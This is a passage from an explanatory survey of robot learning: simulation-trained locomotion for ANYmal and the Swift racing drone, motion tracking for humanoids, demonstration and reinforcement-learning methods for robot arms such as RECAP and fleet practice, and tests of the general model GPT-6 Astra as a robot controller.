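which is the usual expected reward, averaged over all the versions. A policy that works only on ground with one exact friction will score badly, so training favours one that copes with the whole range. The real robot then only has to behave enough like the versions it practised on. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved every robot at ten-second intervals. Hwangbo and colleagues had earlier varied the masses of the robot's parts by up to 15%. The price is that a policy which has to suit many robots may be more cautious than any one of them requires.

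### ANYmal leaves the laboratory

ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, so the force arrives late and is hard to calculate. Hwangbo and colleagues had the real robot move its legs for less than four minutes and trained a small network to predict the force each motor would produce, including any delay. They then used this network in the simulator where the walking policies were trained. When the simulator instead used idealised motors, or a motor model the researchers had tuned by hand for more than a week, the resulting policy could not take a single step on the real robot without falling.

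With the learned motor model, ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record. Another policy, which had practised getting up after a fall, righted the robot from all nine positions the researchers put it in.

These tests took place on flat floors. A year later, in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues tried to get ANYmal to cross rough ground without cameras, using only its sense of its own joints and movements. Reinforcement learning alone failed to train such a policy in a reasonable time, so they first trained a teacher. The simulator gave the teacher the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and the contact forces, which helped it learn quickly. A student limited to the robot's own senses then walked in simulation while the teacher labelled each situation with the action to take, as in DAgger.

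Ortega and colleagues suggested this remedy for a learner whose expert knows more than it does. The student can also use its recent movements to infer some of the missing information. If a leg stops short in mid-swing, for instance, it has probably hit something. When the real robot caught a foot, the student lifted it higher on the next step, a reflex that nobody had programmed.

The simulated ground was always rigid, yet the real ANYmal walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water. It carried a 10 kg load that it had never practised with. In an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, the policy controlled two robots through four hour-long missions without a failure. The engineers helped by supplying a basic stepping rhythm for the policy to adjust. Lee and colleagues note that the robot will walk off a cliff if someone tells it to,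 because it walks without sight.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

Drone racing is a fairer test of whether a machine needs demonstrations, because they would be easy to get. A human pilot wears a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera, and steers by setting the total thrust and the speed of rotation. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that gives the same kind of command. Swift could have been trained to imitate expert pilots, but it learned entirely from its own practice.

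Swift practised with 100 simulated drones for 50 minutes. At each step, the drone earned reward mainly for how much closer it had got to the next gate. It also earned reward for keeping its camera on the gate and flying smoothly, and lost reward for crashing.

Kaufmann and colleagues flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds and recorded how its motion differed from the simulator's predictions and how far off its estimates of its own position were. They added these errors to the simulator, rather than varying the physics at random, and trained the policy a little longer. In simulated tests with either realistic air forces or realistic position estimates, a policy trained on randomly varied physics could not complete a single lap. A racing drone flies close to the limit of its motors, which probably leaves little room for a cautious policy.

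Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the fastest human race. Swift took tighter turns than the pilots, perhaps because its value function let it plan further ahead.

Swift and the pilots each had advantages. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and had an onboard motion sensor, whereas pilots can't feel the drone's movements. The pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often. Swift was also less robust than the pilots. It had not practised recovering from crashes, and a change in the lighting could make it fail. It took no account of its opponent, and four of its ten losses were caused by collisions with the other drone.

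In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) dealt with that last weakness by training against a league of varied opponents, as AlphaStar did. In simulation, four copies of a policy that had practised alone took the same line when they raced each other, and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. The league-trained policy raced Schaepper on a real track. In five one-against-one races it completed every lap, while he completed 53% of the distance on average before crashing. In four races against three autonomous drones, he averaged 58% and the drones averaged 92%. These were only nine races against one pilot, and external cameras gave the drones everyone's exact position, an advantage Swift did not have.

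Top human drone racers also build their skill over many years of practice in simulated and real races, according to *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents*.

### Human motion as a target

Developers of humanoid robots do use human demonstrations, but they use them to avoid designing a separate reward for each skill, which is slow. A reward for walking doesn't help a robot learn to dance or get up from the floor. Recordings of people moving, which the film and games industries have made for decades, show what thousands of skills should look like.

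A robot can't learn to move just by replaying recordings of people. A recording contains the positions of a person's limbs but not the forces that put them there, and those forces would be wrong for a different body. To hold out a 3.5 kg arm whose centre of mass is 30 cm from the shoulder, a person's shoulder has to supply a torque (turning force) of about 10 newton-metres. A robot arm of the same length that weighs 5 kg needs about 15, so it would sag if given the person's torque. Copying the joint angles isn't enough either, because a robot with a heavier chest or shorter feet may fall over in a pose that a person can hold. OpenAI could infer the key presses behind a Minecraft video because its agent used the same keyboard controls as the players, but a robot and a person have no shared set of controls.

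Motion tracking gets around this by treating the recording as a goal. Software first adapts the recorded poses to the robot's proportions, which roboticists call retargeting. The robot then practises in simulation with a reward for staying close to the adapted poses. In *HuMiT* (2026), the tracking part of this reward is

Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−eᵢ / δᵢ²)

where eᵢ is an error, such as how far the body parts are from their target positions or how much their speeds differ, wᵢ is its weight and δᵢ sets how much error is tolerable. Reinforcement learning finds the motor commands that earn this reward. The person supplies the movement, and the robot discovers by trial and error how to produce it without falling.

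*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy this way on 700 hours of recorded human motion, using 128 graphics processors for a week. On a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, the policy reproduced 123 of 124 movements. In simulation, it stayed upright in 197 of 200 walking and running tests, compared with 86 for a policy that others had designed specifically for walking.

A year later, the same skill took far less computing. Because every movement obeys the same physics, Liao, Shao and colleagues trained a network to predict what the simulator would do. Their policy practised on these predictions, much as DreamerV3 does, and the network also showed how a small change in each command would change the reward. *SuperMimic* (2026) reports that the policy overtook SONIC after three hours of training on one processor. It failed on 25 of 129,514 test movements, compared with 179 for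 SONIC, and on none after longer training on two processors. The policy still needed its own experience in the simulator, but it learned much more from each attempt.

Success depends on the robot's body as well as the recording. *FRoM-W1* (2026) applied one tracking method to two humanoids in simulation. The method succeeded on 80–90% of movements with the G1 but only 40–50% with the H1. *MimicAll* (2026) trained a single policy for 4,096 variants of 16 kinds of humanoid, with each recording retargeted to every variant. The policy tracked movements for thirty seconds in 98.3% of tests on bodies it had trained with and 93.5% on new variants of the same kinds. So a policy can learn to allow for differences between bodies, provided it gets a description of the body and has practised with many others.

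### A gait nobody demonstrated

Rewarding a robot for moving like a person also discourages it from finding a way of moving that suits it better. For example, the robot Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre final at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, in 45.66 seconds, with its hands held up near its face. Its engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but the robot gradually settled on this posture during rewarded practice in simulation. An engineer at the company told Global Times, in *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), that swinging the arms fast overheats the shoulder motors, so the robot could not have kept it up for the whole distance. Recordings of human runners would not contain this solution, because humans don't have the problem.

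Humanoid robots have improved quickly. In April 2025, 21 of them started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators guided the robots throughout (China Today, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026). A year later, a robot that steered itself won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. At the August games, a larger Tien Kung robot ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds. The human record is 43.03 seconds, and the winning robot the year before took 88.03. The Tien Kung also ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58 (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'*, 2026). These times depend on motors, batteries and cooling as well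 as learning, and running on a prepared track is much easier than moving through a building site.

### Does the practice have to be real?

These robots show that almost all of a body's practice can happen in simulation. The real machines provided measurements from four minutes of leg movements for ANYmal's motors and 50 seconds of flight for Swift. Because walking and flying are bodily skills, these robots can't show whether intelligence in general needs a body.

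Robots can also learn basic walking without a simulator. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur on the real machine, using an algorithm that needed relatively few trials. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reported a robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes of real practice. Rudin and colleagues' training also took 20 minutes, but it packed in 34 days of simulated practice, and their robots also learned to climb stairs and withstand shoves. The advantages of simulation are that falls do no damage and thousands of robots can practise at once.

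Sutton argued for learning throughout life partly because no designer can foresee details such as the wear in one robot's motors. ANYmal handled such details better than his argument would suggest. Hwangbo and colleagues used the same policies for more than three months without retraining, while the robot wore down, gained about 2 kg of equipment and received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. Swift supports Sutton's case better, because it needed data from its own drone and track to fly at the drone's physical limits.

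Simulators are least accurate at modelling contact. On the real G1, SONIC's upper body was about as accurate as in simulation, but the average error at its feet was 54 millimetres, compared with 29 in simulation. Geles and colleagues call their model of the airflow from one drone onto another very coarse. Sensors can also cause problems. Rudin and colleagues had to limit the real ANYmal to 0.6 m/s because its map of the ground was much less accurate than the simulated one.

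Lee and colleagues wrote in 2020 that simulators could hardly represent soft contact, slipping or crumbling ground, but their robot coped with all three. It only had to stay upright and keep moving, which it could do with many different footsteps. A robot that folds a shirt has to get soft material into a particular shape, so errors in simulating the cloth lead to errors in folding it.

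## Robot arms: demonstrations, corrections and practice

Because cloth is hard to simulate, developers who want a robot to fold shirts usually start by having a person fold them with the robot's arms by remote control. During this teleoperation, a computer records the camera images, joint positions and every command. Another robot of the same kind can imitate the recorded movements directly because the recording includes the commands, which a recording of a person dancing lacks. This is a large part of why imitation has progressed further with arms than with legs.

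### How demonstrations train a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from such recordings to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence builds one.

1. The developers start with Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion weights that has learned from images and text.
2. They add a network with 860 million weights to generate movements, and train the whole model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and several kinds of robot.
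3. They train it further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.

Given an instruction, the model first writes the next step in words, such as picking up the coffee cup. It then generates a short series of movements, at 50 commands per second. It does this by removing noise, as a diffusion policy does. If a is a recorded series of movements, ω is random noise and η is a number between 0 and 1, training mixes the two into x = ηa + (1 − η)ω and looks for the weights that

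minimise |f(x, o) − (ω − a)|²

where o is what the robot observes and f is the network's estimate of the difference between the noise and the movement. This is still behaviour cloning, because the score depends only on what the operator did and not on whether the coffee ended up in the cup.

By 2025 this method had produced robots that could attempt a wide range of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released that April, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained. But these robots were unreliable. According to Physical Intelligence's blog post *π∗0.6* (2025), getting a robot to succeed half the time from demonstrations alone isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Other groups' results fit this. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained an earlier Physical Intelligence model on demonstrations of five tasks, including folding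 clothes and packing a phone into its box, and the model succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), Fang, Li and colleagues gave π0.5 fifty demonstrations of each of eight simpler tasks, such as opening a drawer, and it succeeded 55% of the time.

Long tasks make this worse. To pack the phone, the robot places five objects in the box and closes it. If it gets each of these six steps right 90% of the time, it finishes only 53% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99% on each step. Mistakes also add up, as they do for cars.

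### More recordings, or more varied ones

One remedy is to collect more demonstrations, but it matters which ones. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder argues that language models kept improving with more web pages because almost every page added something new. Robot developers have no such source, so somebody has to perform each new demonstration. *Physical AI* points out that recognising a new cup doesn't tell a robot how to grip it, so pictures from the web can't fully make up for the missing demonstrations.

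*Learning from Fleet Experience* provides some evidence that repetition in one place can do harm. After the demonstrations, operators watched the robots work and took over when something went wrong, and the policy learned from these corrections. When all the corrections came from one robot, success on the three hardest tasks could fall below where it had been before any corrections, probably because the policy adapted to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The policy generally did better with corrections from more robots, although the gains levelled off on two tasks and partly reversed on the third. Each robot contributed the same amount of time, so larger groups supplied both more data and more variety, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

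### Judging each movement

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method that aims to make robots more reliable by letting them practise. A robot can't simply imitate its own attempts, because it would copy its mistakes too, so RECAP labels each movement according to whether it helped. The method repeats three steps.

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
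2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success. It gives situations that usually end in failure a very low value.
3. The policy trains on all the data, with a label attached to every movement that marks it as better or worse than expected.

In the second step, each time step costs 1 and a failed attempt adds a large penalty. If V(o) is the predicted total from a situation o, it is minus the number of steps remaining when the robot is heading for success. The advantage of what the robot did over the next 50 steps is

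A = −50 + V(o₅₀) − V(o₀)

where o₀ is the situation at the start and o₅₀ the one 50 steps later. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps. If it predicts 900 after the robot has acted for 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. If it predicts 1,200, the advantage is −250.

This helps to find the movement that caused a failure. A robot making espresso may struggle to fit the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine because it picked the basket up at the wrong angle half a minute earlier. Once the value function has learned that this grip often leads to failure, its prediction drops when the robot takes hold that way, which identifies the grasp rather than the insertion as the mistake.

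The label is text added to the model's input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". During fine-tuning, the developers usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the robot's new data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they counted only about 10% as positive. They always counted operators' corrections as positive. When the robot works, its input always includes the positive label, so it produces actions like those labeled positive in training.

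The two levers show why this works and why it can take several rounds. Suppose earlier players pulled B 30% of the time. In 100 pulls, A pays out 42 times and B 24 times, and the learner marks those 66 pulls as positive. B accounts for 24 of them, so a policy that imitates only the positive pulls will choose B 36% of the time. If the learner plays again with this policy and trains on the new pulls, B's share rises to 43%, and after ten such rounds it is 88%. But if nobody has ever pulled B, its share stays at zero. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this limit: their robot finds new ways of acting only through the randomness in its policy and through corrections, which they think is enough when imitation has already produced reasonable behaviour.

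### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on tasks with time limits. The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso, for instance, and 600 to fold, label and stack a cardboard box. The table gives the company's own results, comparing each final model with the version that had learned the task only from demonstrations.

| Task | Attempts collected for RECAP | Successes per hour | Final success rate |
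|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 without help | Up by 50% | Over 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 without help, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90%, with about half as many failures |
| Double espresso | 414 without help, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Over 90%, with about half as many failures |
| Cardboard boxes | 1,200 without help, 720 with corrections | Doubled | About 90% |

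Box assembly needed two rounds, with successes per hour falling after the first and rising sharply after the second. In most of the remaining failures, the robot ran out of time. Outside these tests, the company's robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled 59 boxes in a factory that packs chocolates.

The T-shirt task is the best evidence that practice did something that more imitation would not have done. Operators gave the robot no corrections on this task, because it had become about as fast as they were and they found it hard to improve on what it did. The success rate rose above 90% after 300 attempts on four robots, and another 300 attempts mainly increased speed.

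Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on the same data with another method, which gives little weight to movements with a low advantage and so comes close to imitating only the good ones. This policy succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. The result suggests that bad movements are useful for training when they are labelled as bad.

In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper's main text, this came from reinforcement learning without any corrections, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so this result is weaker evidence for practice than the T-shirt result. The study also didn't compare its method with having operators spend the same number of hours recording new demonstrations.

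### Faster than the demonstrators

A robot that fits a plug into a socket has to be accurate to a fraction of a millimetre, so it can fail because of errors that an operator barely notices. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a way to practise only this difficult part of a task. The vision-language-action model (VLA) stays fixed. It gives a much smaller network a compact summary of its observations and a proposed movement, which the smaller network learns to adjust by trial and error. Because the network is small, a computer on the robot can update it hundreds of times per second, so the robot improves from one attempt to the next.

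The company tested this on an Ethernet cable, a power cord, a zip tie and a tiny screw. The robot learned to insert the Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of practice, spread over two hours because people had to reset the equipment between attempts. A typical insertion then took 66 time steps, compared with 228 before practice and 146 for a human operator. Half of the robot's insertions were faster than any of the demonstrations it had learned from.

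A model trained by imitation can sometimes surpass its teachers by averaging out their mistakes, as the chess models did. Averaging can't easily explain the robot's speed, because no operator had demonstrated insertions that fast. The robot found them by trying movements and keeping those that worked, which shows that practice can take a robot beyond its demonstrations. It doesn't show that the robot is more dexterous than a person, because the operators were working by remote control and could probably plug in a cable much faster with their own hands.

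### Ninety-six robots packing phones

A company with many robots can pool their practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested a method for this, Collective Experience Learning, on up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. The robots had already learned from demonstrations and corrections. They then worked without help during each attempt, and afterwards people reset the table and recorded whether the attempt had succeeded.

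The method has no value function. When a robot fails, a program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt and searches the fleet's successful attempts for the moments that look most similar. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments. So if one robot fumbles a charger, the whole fleet gets extra training on how other robots handled chargers successfully.

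The researchers ran 120 tests per task on two robots that had not contributed any data.

| Task | Robots in training | Failures after corrections | Failures after the fleet's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 18.3% | 6.7% |
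| Packing a phone | 96 | 20.8% | 1.7% |

The policy's average success rate was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after corrections and 97.3% after practice. Six human operators controlling the robots remotely succeeded about 81% of the time. Corrections, which are a form of imitation, brought the policy roughly to the operators' level, and practice raised it well above that level.

With 16 robots, the policy for packing phones improved from 79.2% to 86.7% when the search used its failures to determine what it trained on. When the researchers turned off the search and had the policy imitate all of the fleet's successes equally, it fell from 79.2% to 64.2%, so more imitation made it worse even though the attempts it copied had succeeded. Practice with only eight robots also left the policy worse than it started, while practice with 96 brought it to 98.3%.

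The researchers also ran versions of Physical Intelligence's two methods from the same starting point. Both raised average success from 81% to between 85% and 86%, a smaller gain than the researchers' own method achieved. But they gave RECAP only one round of training and ran the other method, which is for precise steps, on a single robot, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either would work if its developers ran it.

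This way of learning still takes a lot of human work. In the main run, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a day, and people had to judge the results and lay out the manual, cable, charger, case and phone again. But the work required less skill because nobody had to demonstrate anything.

### A robot that chooses what to practise

Fang and colleagues tried to remove most of this work as well. They observed that a robot able to restore any scene after a failure would already have much of the skill it was supposed to be learning. Their system, FIND, instead looks at whatever the last attempt left on the table and picks a task that is possible from there. The eight tasks come in pairs in which each task undoes the other, such as hanging a mug on a rack and taking it off.

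GPT-5.6 Terra, a general AI model, identifies the possible tasks from a camera image. The system then picks one at random, weighting each task by the robot's recent failure rate. If the robot fails to close the drawer 10% of the time and fails to hang the mug 70% of the time, it will practise with the mug seven times as often. GPT-5.6 Terra then compares images from before and after the attempt to judge whether the robot succeeded. In a check on 100 pairs of images, its judgements matched people's every time.

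FIND leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small network to correct its movements. It applies a correction only when a value function predicts that it will help. Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed a person's help 30 times, mostly because it had dropped something in an awkward position. It worked for up to 48 minutes without help.

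The robot improved much less when the system chose tasks without regard to the robot's weaknesses. So it helped to decide what to practise, which is a kind of exploration. But FIND chose from a fixed list, and Fang and colleagues assume that the VLA can already do each task some of the time. Imitation supplied the first successes here, as it did with language models.

### The case for more data

Generalist AI, a company that trains models for several kinds of robot, has relied more on scale. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argues that robots improve predictably with more data and computing power, as language models do. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that the company gathered this data by giving people pincers to wear while they worked with their hands. The pincers record small movements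 as well as images, so the data includes the actions that Minecraft videos lacked, and no robot has to be present.

By April 2026 the company had more than half a million hours (about 57 years) of such data, which it used to train GEN-1 from scratch. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports the company's claim that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with 64% for its predecessor, and needs only about an hour of robot data to learn each one. According to longform.social, the company also showed GEN-1 folding 86 T-shirts in a row and servicing robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times without intervention.

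If these results hold up, they are the best evidence that enough observation can replace most of a robot's practice. A robot with a 64% success rate completes ten jobs in a row about 1% of the time, while one with a 99% success rate does so 90% of the time. But the success rates come from the company and cover simple tasks that it chose. Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* against relying on companies' videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Long unbroken runs partly answer that objection, but the company may still have picked convenient tasks and surroundings. According to The Robot Report, Generalist itself says that GEN-1 can't solve every task and that some would need more than 99% success to be useful.

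The GEN-1 result also doesn't isolate the effect of data. The company changed its reinforcement learning at the same time as its pretraining, so practice may account for some of the rise from 64% to 99%.

Its successor, GEN-1.5, is a more striking case of imitation. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that a person can perform a task once with a simple pair of pincers, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot will then attempt it with the objects in new positions. The model's weights don't change, so this is in-context learning. In another test, a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush was given a banana instead, and used it to sweep. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist describes the single demonstration as a reminder of something the model can almost do already. A few seconds can't teach a robot how to grip,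 so that skill must come from earlier training.

### Should robots practise in reality or in simulation?

Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. He says practice on problems with checkable answers largely stopped language models from guessing confidently and from treating their own mistakes as evidence. Most of the computing power for training them, by his account, now goes into such practice. He thinks robots are still at the imitation stage and have the same trouble with reliability. He also thinks people can't feasibly correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable.

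Physical Intelligence would mostly agree with this, but it differs from Vedder on where robots should practise. Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" in building simulations from real scenes, training in them and moving the result back to real robots. He means traditional simulators, in which programmers write the physics, rather than world models that learn it. Physical Intelligence expects robots at work to become perhaps the largest source of training data. It would use demonstrations to introduce new behaviour, corrections to refine it, and the robots' own experience to perfect it.

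The main objection to simulation is that a policy adapts to the simulator's errors. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, makes this point about recent work in which AI agents write the simulations and the rewards. Such a policy fits the simulator's assumptions instead of the friction, loose gears and sensor noise of a real arm, so somebody still has to test it on one. Simulators are also worst at handling contact, and plugging in a cable or folding a shirt is nearly all contact. It also takes a lot of work to build a simulation that captures the properties that decide whether a robot succeeds, as Lorica (2026) notes in *I changed my mind about world models*, though AI agents that write simulations could reduce this work.

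The results from 2025 and 2026 show that practice on real arms works, but not that practice in simulation would have failed, because none of these studies tried both. The time required also gives some support to Vedder's argument. The 96 robots spent about 660 robot-hours in one day on packing phones. A thousand tasks at that rate would take 660,000 robot-hours, more than all the data Generalist had collected for GEN-1, and people would have to reset the table throughout. Practice with the Ethernet cable took only 15 minutes, but it covered one short step of a task the robot could already do. Practice on real arms therefore looks feasible for perfecting a few valuable skills. For a robot to do almost anything, either much of what it learns on one task has to carry over to the next, or most of its practice has to happen somewhere that requires fewer robot-hours and less human help.

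## GPT-6 Astra: a general model controls robots it has not practised on

In September 2026, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, could control robot arms without fine-tuning for the robot or the task. OpenAI had released it on 3 September without presenting it as a robot controller. Astra also worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people.

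Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra included 3D models of a house and a car transmission, which suggested that it might be good at other spatial tasks. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five iterations. In early tests reported in 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20.

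### From camera images to joint movements

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest early test. They had Astra control a simulated two-armed robot by repeating a four-step loop up to 100 times per attempt.

1. Astra receives the instruction, images from three cameras, and the position and angle of each gripper. It gets no depth measurements, so it has to judge distances from the images.
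2. It replies with a target, such as a new position for the right gripper, and a note explaining the movement.
3. Ordinary software checks whether the arm can reach the target and calculates how each joint should move.
4. The arm moves. Astra then gets new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target.

The third step takes geometry but no learning. Suppose an arm has two sections of length L, and the gripper has to be at a distance d from the shoulder. The angle φ between the two sections at the elbow must then satisfy

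d = 2L sin(φ/2)

If both sections of the arm are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm away, the elbow has to bend to 60 degrees. Real arms have more joints and need longer formulas, but Astra never has to work them out because it only chooses where the gripper should go. Astra had no ready-made commands for picking things up or putting them down, and its weights stayed fixed.

### Ahead of forty robot policies

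Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks, and gave it 50 attempts at each. Its average success rate over the 2,100 trials was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. The table shows the success rates for each of the benchmark's five kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 | Best of the 40 policies on these tasks |
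|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Changed objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from the first two rows. In 40% of attempts, it completed an equation by placing the right symbol, which none of the robot policies ever did. But it never inserted a set of tubes into a rack, while DM0.5 did so 59% of the time.

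With the same software moving the arms, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88% of trials, and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.92% of a smaller number of trials. The software alone therefore can't explain Astra's results.

The comparison with the robot policies is less even. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a description of each task and of the stages that earn partial credit, but did not rerun the robot policies with the same text. The description didn't include any movements, but it could help a model that reads well. They ran each language model with only one random seed, so a lead of three percentage points over DM0.5 is not very reliable. The difference of almost 30 points on open-ended tasks is much more convincing.

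Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped because it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 attempts they kept succeeded completely. These attempts were selected, so they don't give a reliable success rate.

### Choosing an action and carrying it out

In one RoboDojo task, the robot has to pick out the mahjong tile that matches the one its opponent has just played. Astra did not complete the task in any of its 50 attempts, although Zhang and colleagues describe one in which it chose the right tile. The best robot policy succeeded 90% of the time. When building a tower, Astra reached for the next block and knocked over the ones it had already stacked.

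Some of these failures probably happen because Astra judges distance by eye. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, asked Astra to estimate how far away objects were. Its average errors in three example tasks were between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres. Such an error hardly matters when dropping a block into a wide bowl, but it is far too large for putting a tube into a hole. Astra can correct its aim as the gripper gets closer, though each correction uses up part of its budget. Perfect depth information raised Astra's success rate on four difficult tasks from 47.5% to 67.5%, but didn't eliminate the failures.

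The robotics company Galbot tested a wider range of skills in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten tasks, mostly picking things up with one arm and putting them down, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. π0.5, a model trained on robot demonstrations of other tasks, succeeded in 18.

The result reversed when the robot had hands with fingers. The team scored ten tasks from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress, and fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each. Astra averaged 16.6 points, π0.5 averaged 44.2, and the two together averaged 61.6. In the combined system, π0.5 proposed the movements, and Astra either accepted them or replaced them with its own. Astra supplied only 12% of the movements, mostly to deal with missed grasps, dropped objects and bad placements. So Astra could often recognise what had gone wrong in tasks it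 could hardly do by itself.

Another test separated holding an object from moving it. A simulated hand started with a block in its grasp and had to keep turning it at a set speed. Astra held on to the block in all five runs, as did a policy trained for this task by reinforcement learning. But the trained policy kept the block close to the target angle 63.5% of the time, and Astra only 4.4%. Turning a block in the hand requires some fingers to let go and take a new hold while the others support it, but Astra mostly kept its fingers where they were.

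Walking was harder still. The team asked Astra to plan a humanoid robot's movements through an obstacle course, while an already trained controller made the robot follow the plan as closely as it could. For each half-second of movement, Astra had to produce 1,625 numbers that were consistent with one another. It failed all five attempts, although it kept notes between attempts and saw an example of walking before the last one. In the last attempt, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds but stopped 6.5 metres short of the goal. A motion planner trained for the purpose finished the course in 13 seconds.

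The simulator also paused during each call to Astra. The 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls of about 40 seconds each, or almost three hours. A real robot would have fallen over long before the second instruction arrived. Astra was slow with robot arms too. Zhou and colleagues found that an average RoboDojo attempt took 28 minutes, more than ten times as long as with a group of specialised policies.

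### When the training data run out

The Galbot team also compared Astra and π0.5 on household tasks for a wheeled robot with an arm. π0.5 had trained on only some of these tasks. Each figure in the table covers 25 attempts.

| Task | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills π0.5 had trained on | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Combinations it had trained on | 12% | 16% | 28% |
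| New combinations | 4% | 56% | 36% |

Astra did best on tasks that π0.5's training data didn't cover. On the new combinations, it also did better alone than with π0.5's help, perhaps because it had to spend time correcting π0.5's unsuitable proposals. The samples are small, and over all 75 attempts the difference between Astra alone and Astra with π0.5 could easily be chance. But the difference on new combinations, 14 successes against one, is large and fits the RoboDojo results. A policy trained on robot demonstrations learns how to move, but often can't apply this to a task outside the demonstrations. Astra more often works out what a new task requires, and then succeeds if the movements are easy enough.

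### What had Astra learned from?

Astra had not practised these tasks on these robots for the tests, but we can't infer from this what its earlier training contained. Vedder writes that Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to pretrain on both first-person video of people and recordings of teleoperation, and that this gave it the ability to control robots. He cites a report of robot tests by another group, Robocurve, not a document from OpenAI.

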